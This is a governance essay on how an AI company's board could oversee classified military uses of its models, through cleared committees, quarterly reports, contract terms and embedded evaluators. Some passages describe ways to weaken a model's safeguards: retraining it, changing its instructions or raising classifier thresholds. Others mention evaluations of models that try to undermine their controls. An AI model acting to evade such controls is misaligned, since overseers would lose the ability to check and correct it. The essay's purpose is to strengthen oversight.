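Some secrecy is justified, because if 4,000 employees could read how an agency uses a model, an enemy could probably learn it too. Forethought accepts this, and recommends having several government bodies oversee military capabilities rather than sharing the capabilities widely. The executive order on classification bars officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. A cleared person who suspects they have done so can challenge the decision, but a director excluded from access to classified information can't, because she doesn't know what was classified.

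The government adds its own checks. Investigators vet everyone with access, and agency lawyers, inspectors general and congressional committees may examine a programme that the company's board can't. More people may therefore know about a secret use than are on the company's own list. But investigators vet people for their ability to protect secrets, which doesn't establish that they will respect a company's usage limits.

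Official reviewers may also lack independence from the officials whose requests they would review. Staff at a Commerce Department centre for AI safety were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the White House had completed a voluntary framework for evaluating AI models by 1 August but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later found that it was still unpublished. Neither case involves a classified contract or shows misconduct, but both are reasons for a company not to rely on government review alone.

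Directors who are excluded from classified work can still dismiss the chief executive or refuse the work, which gives the executive a reason to behave. This threat is a weak deterrent to a secret agreement, because directors are unlikely to dismiss a successful chief executive on suspicion alone. The board has much more leverage before the company signs a contract, when it can refuse to proceed until it gets the oversight it wants.

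### Seven measures a board could adopt

The table gives the basic terms of each measure. The entries on consent and cost are mostly inferences from the rules, and the last column gives the closest publicly known practice.

| Measure | Who must agree | Main cost | Closest known practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear several directors before signing | The board, the directors, the sponsor and DCSA | Delay and intrusive background checks | Lockheed Martin requires at least three cleared independent directors on its committee |
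| Cleared committee with safety directors | The board, plus DCSA under a mitigation agreement | Directors' time and access to secure rooms | Defence contractors have such committees, without seats for a safety body |
| Regular unclassified reports | The contracting agency, for any fact it might classify | Staff time each quarter | Lockheed's committee reports to the board as far as classification allows |
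| Contract terms that name overseers | The contracting agency | Bargaining power, and perhaps the contract | None known |
| Cleared safety staff who report to the committee | The company for the reporting line, the government for access | Scarce cleared researchers | OpenAI has cleared safety researchers but has not said whom they report to |
| Separate subsidiary | Both boards and DCSA | A second set of officers and security staff | Google has a subsidiary for government business |
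| Committee consent for altered models | The board, and the customer if a contract already promises changes | Slower changes | OpenAI's foundation committee can halt releases, but its power over altered versions is unclear |

### Clearing directors before the company signs

A company can't clear directors before it has a sponsor and a need for access, so the bid is the practical time to start. The board can then make overseeing classified work part of certain directors' duties and submit their clearance applications along with the executives'. It should also resolve that managers may not sign a classified contract until two non-executives chosen by the safety trust have clearances. Without that resolution, managers could sign as soon as the required officials were cleared and let the other applications stall.

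DCSA can block the plan by deciding that the directors do not need access or by denying one of them a clearance. The company can reduce the risk from a denial by nominating an extra candidate. If, for example, each candidate independently has an 80% chance of getting a clearance, the chance that at least two get one is 64% with two candidates and about 90% with three.

The example company has no spare director who could be cleared, because one of the trust's three directors is not a US citizen. A trust that expects the company to take on classified work would have to consider citizenship when it fills a board seat, which might mean passing over a better candidate. DCSA might also ask why three directors need access if two are enough.

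### Giving the safety body seats on a cleared committee

Forethought recommends strong, independent boards with authority over AI projects. For classified work, a company could start from a defence contractor's committee charter and add seats for directors from the safety body and a duty to check classified uses against the company's published limits.

On a committee of the example company's two executives, its chair and the trust's two eligible directors, the trust's directors could be outvoted three to two. If the executives attend only to answer questions, the trust's directors have two of the three votes.

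OpenAI would need different wording. Its foundation appoints every director of the company, including the chief executive, so any of them could fill a seat reserved for "a director chosen by the foundation." The charter would have to require a director who also serves on the foundation's safety committee. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano serve on that committee but are only observers on the company's board. They could advise the new committee if they had clearances, but they couldn't vote, because the voting members of a committee that exercises the board's powers must be directors.

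An agency could accept the committee and still decide that some of its members have no need to know about a particular programme. If it briefed only the chair, the trust's two votes would be useless. The charter could require that at least one trust director have access to a programme before anyone approves it. The agency might then give the work to a competitor, but the board would have knowingly accepted that risk.

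The government could also withdraw a director's clearance later. If the charter requires a trust director's vote, the withdrawal would prevent new approvals until the trust found a replacement and DCSA cleared that person. The company should decide beforehand whether existing work continues in the meantime. Continuing would favour the customer, while stopping would pressure the trust to choose someone the government likes.

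### Reports that excluded directors can read

A quarterly report could give the number of classified programmes, their total value, the customers, the exceptions to company policy and the number of serious incidents. This is the cheapest of the measures and helps every director, including those who can never get a clearance.

Suppose the example company reports six programmes worth $40 million, two exceptions and no incidents. The next report shows seven programmes worth $42 million and nine exceptions. The excluded directors don't know what the exceptions were for, but they can see that exceptions are becoming routine. They could refuse new contracts until the cleared committee has reviewed all nine.

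The agency may object that even these numbers reveal something, especially in combination. Publishing ranges instead of exact numbers can help. Since 2015 federal law has let companies use broad bands, such as 0 to 499, to publish how many secret national security demands for user data they receive. A company with few programmes would need narrower bands, such as "one to five exceptions", and a separate agreement with each agency. If an agency keeps its name secret, the report could list it as an undisclosed customer.

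Managers can make the report misleading more easily than the agency can. They might record a permanent change to a usage limit as a new policy instead of an exception, or count ten related failures as one incident. The cleared committee should define "exception" and "incident" and compare the totals with the classified records. The report should also count the exceptions that customers requested, because a sudden fall in refusals could show that managers had stopped resisting those requests.

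### Naming the overseers in the contract

Listing safety tests in a contract strengthens researchers' claim to need-to-know, and listing oversight duties can do the same for a company's overseers. For example, the contract could require members of a specific committee to check each quarter that classified uses stay within the agreed limits. It should identify those members by post rather than by name, so that the access doesn't lapse when someone resigns.

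Forethought considers contracts a particularly promising way to divide power between companies and governments, partly because a government can't rewrite the terms alone. It suggests giving both sides a veto over especially dangerous projects. An agency can still refuse such terms at the start, or move the most sensitive part of the work into a special access programme with its own list of approved people.

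The contract clauses OpenAI published refer to the surveillance and weapons laws and policies as they stood when the parties signed, and OpenAI says later changes would not loosen those limits. Someone with access would have to compare actual uses with the older standards, but the clauses do not assign that job to anyone and name no director or committee.

A company that asks for named overseers on its own may lose the contract. RUSI argues that shared standards would make government pressure easier to resist. The Pentagon told OpenAI it planned to set up a working group of leaders from AI companies, cloud providers and its own staff. That group would be a natural place to propose a common clause, but it would consist of the executives and officials the clause is meant to check, so directors should ask to see the proposal.

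### Safety staff who can go straight to the committee

Committee members who meet a few times a year won't notice that someone has weakened a classifier, but a cleared safety researcher might. The company can let that researcher report to the committee without going through the executive who sold the contract, and it doesn't need government permission to do so.

Any decision to move the researcher, cut their pay or end their access should also require the committee's approval. Otherwise a manager could respond to an awkward finding by moving the researcher to an unclassified project. The manager could then justify ending the researcher's access, because people are supposed to lose access when they no longer need it.

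The route fails if no committee member has access to the researcher's programme, because the researcher then can't explain the problem to anyone on the committee. The researcher could still send an agreed unclassified message, such as "a member should request access to programme seven", so that the committee at least knows where to look. The contracting agency should approve the wording in advance so that the researcher doesn't have to guess whether it reveals classified information.

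### Why a subsidiary can make oversight worse

A separate subsidiary can make a clearance easier to get, but it usually weakens oversight, because the parent has to exclude itself and may have to promise not to interfere in classified contracts.

The company can restore some of its oversight by giving the trust's directors seats on the subsidiary's board, with clearances for those posts. The parent can also keep ownership of the models and license them to the subsidiary one version at a time. If the licence requires safety tests on each new version, the parent can decide whether to license that version without seeing any classified information.

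DCSA might object that a parent with power over each version of a model still influences classified work, especially if the parent could withdraw a model already in use. A subsidiary therefore suits a company that mainly struggles to get its owners cleared or to keep foreign staff away from classified work, but it offers little to a company that only wants better oversight.

### Consent before anyone alters a model

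The most useful rule would bar managers from supplying an altered model for classified work without the cleared committee's consent. The other measures mostly help people find out what has happened, but this one would make a secret agreement harder to carry out. In the target-selection example, the chief executive, the official and the engineers would also need two of the committee's three members to agree. If the charter required a trust director's vote, at least one person management did not choose would have to agree.

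The rule's effect depends on what counts as an alteration. Engineers can make a model more permissive by retraining it, changing its standing instructions, or raising the score at which a classifier blocks a request. Managers can get around a rule that covers only retraining by using the other methods, but if the rule covers every adjustment, the committee will spend its meetings on trivial changes. A sensible test would be whether a change makes the model answer requests it previously refused or weakens the monitoring of its use.

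Forethought recommends taking a digital fingerprint of a model's weights, a short code that a computer calculates from them, and storing copies in several safe places. The committee could record the fingerprint of each version it approves, and a cleared engineer could then check the version in use against that record. A different fingerprint would prove that the weights had changed, but not how or why. The fingerprint doesn't cover the instructions or classifiers around the model, which need their own records.

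The company must also control the process well enough to enforce the rule. Forethought suggests requiring several people's permission before anyone can use a model without safeguards, and warns that such controls must constrain senior executives too. The company could require two people, one of them from the safety staff, to release a new version to a classified network. Neither control is enough if the customer holds a copy of the weights and can retrain it. The contract would then have to prohibit retraining, and the company would have to trust the customer or secure a right to inspect.

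The rule is weakest when a request is urgent. An agency may say that lives depend on a change tonight, and it may be right. The committee could let one trust director approve an emergency change that lapses after 72 hours unless the full committee agrees to it. If the agency makes an emergency request every week, the committee should treat that as a reason to renegotiate the contract.

### Whether outside evaluators reach classified work

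Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had "employee-like access". Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian technology site that quotes the company's terms. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but can require redactions in narrow categories such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

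This access almost certainly excludes classified work, which most of Anthropic's own employees can't see either. The terms InternetUA quotes do not mention classified information, and there is no public sign that METR's team has been cleared to see any.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Sam Altman had promised employee-level access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the first assessments concern models "during training and internal use". Each assessor gets the access its own assessment requires:

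- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them.
- METR is studying misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce has six weeks to review the company's internal alignment tests, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
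- Goodfire is analysing the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

None of these tasks covers what a government customer does with a finished model. The assessors might find a fault that the classified version shares, but they would not see how it affected a classified operation.

A company could try to get an outside evaluator cleared. Hiring the evaluator as a consultant would compromise its independence, just as hiring a trustee would compromise the trustee's. An agency or the company could instead sponsor the evaluator's organisation for its own facility clearance, if the organisation had a contract for classified work. Either way, the evaluator could not publish classified findings and would have to report them to the cleared committee. Redactions already seriously limit unclassified work. Bot Mutiny reports that METR said Anthropic had redacted most of the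 evidence METR found most informative for its November assessment.

Critics also doubt that evaluators have enough power. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, and cites METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Both are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator. But an evaluator without authority of its own can still inform a board that has ample authority, and directors would notice if managers ended the evaluator's access after an unwelcome report.

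Boards could adapt part of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI to classified work. Apollo can't publish a finding based only on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Similarly, a board could have an uncleared evaluator ask every quarter whether each model supplied for classified use had passed the same safety tests as the public version. If the contracting agency agreed to the question in advance, the company could confirm this or decline to, and the evaluator would report its response to all nine directors.
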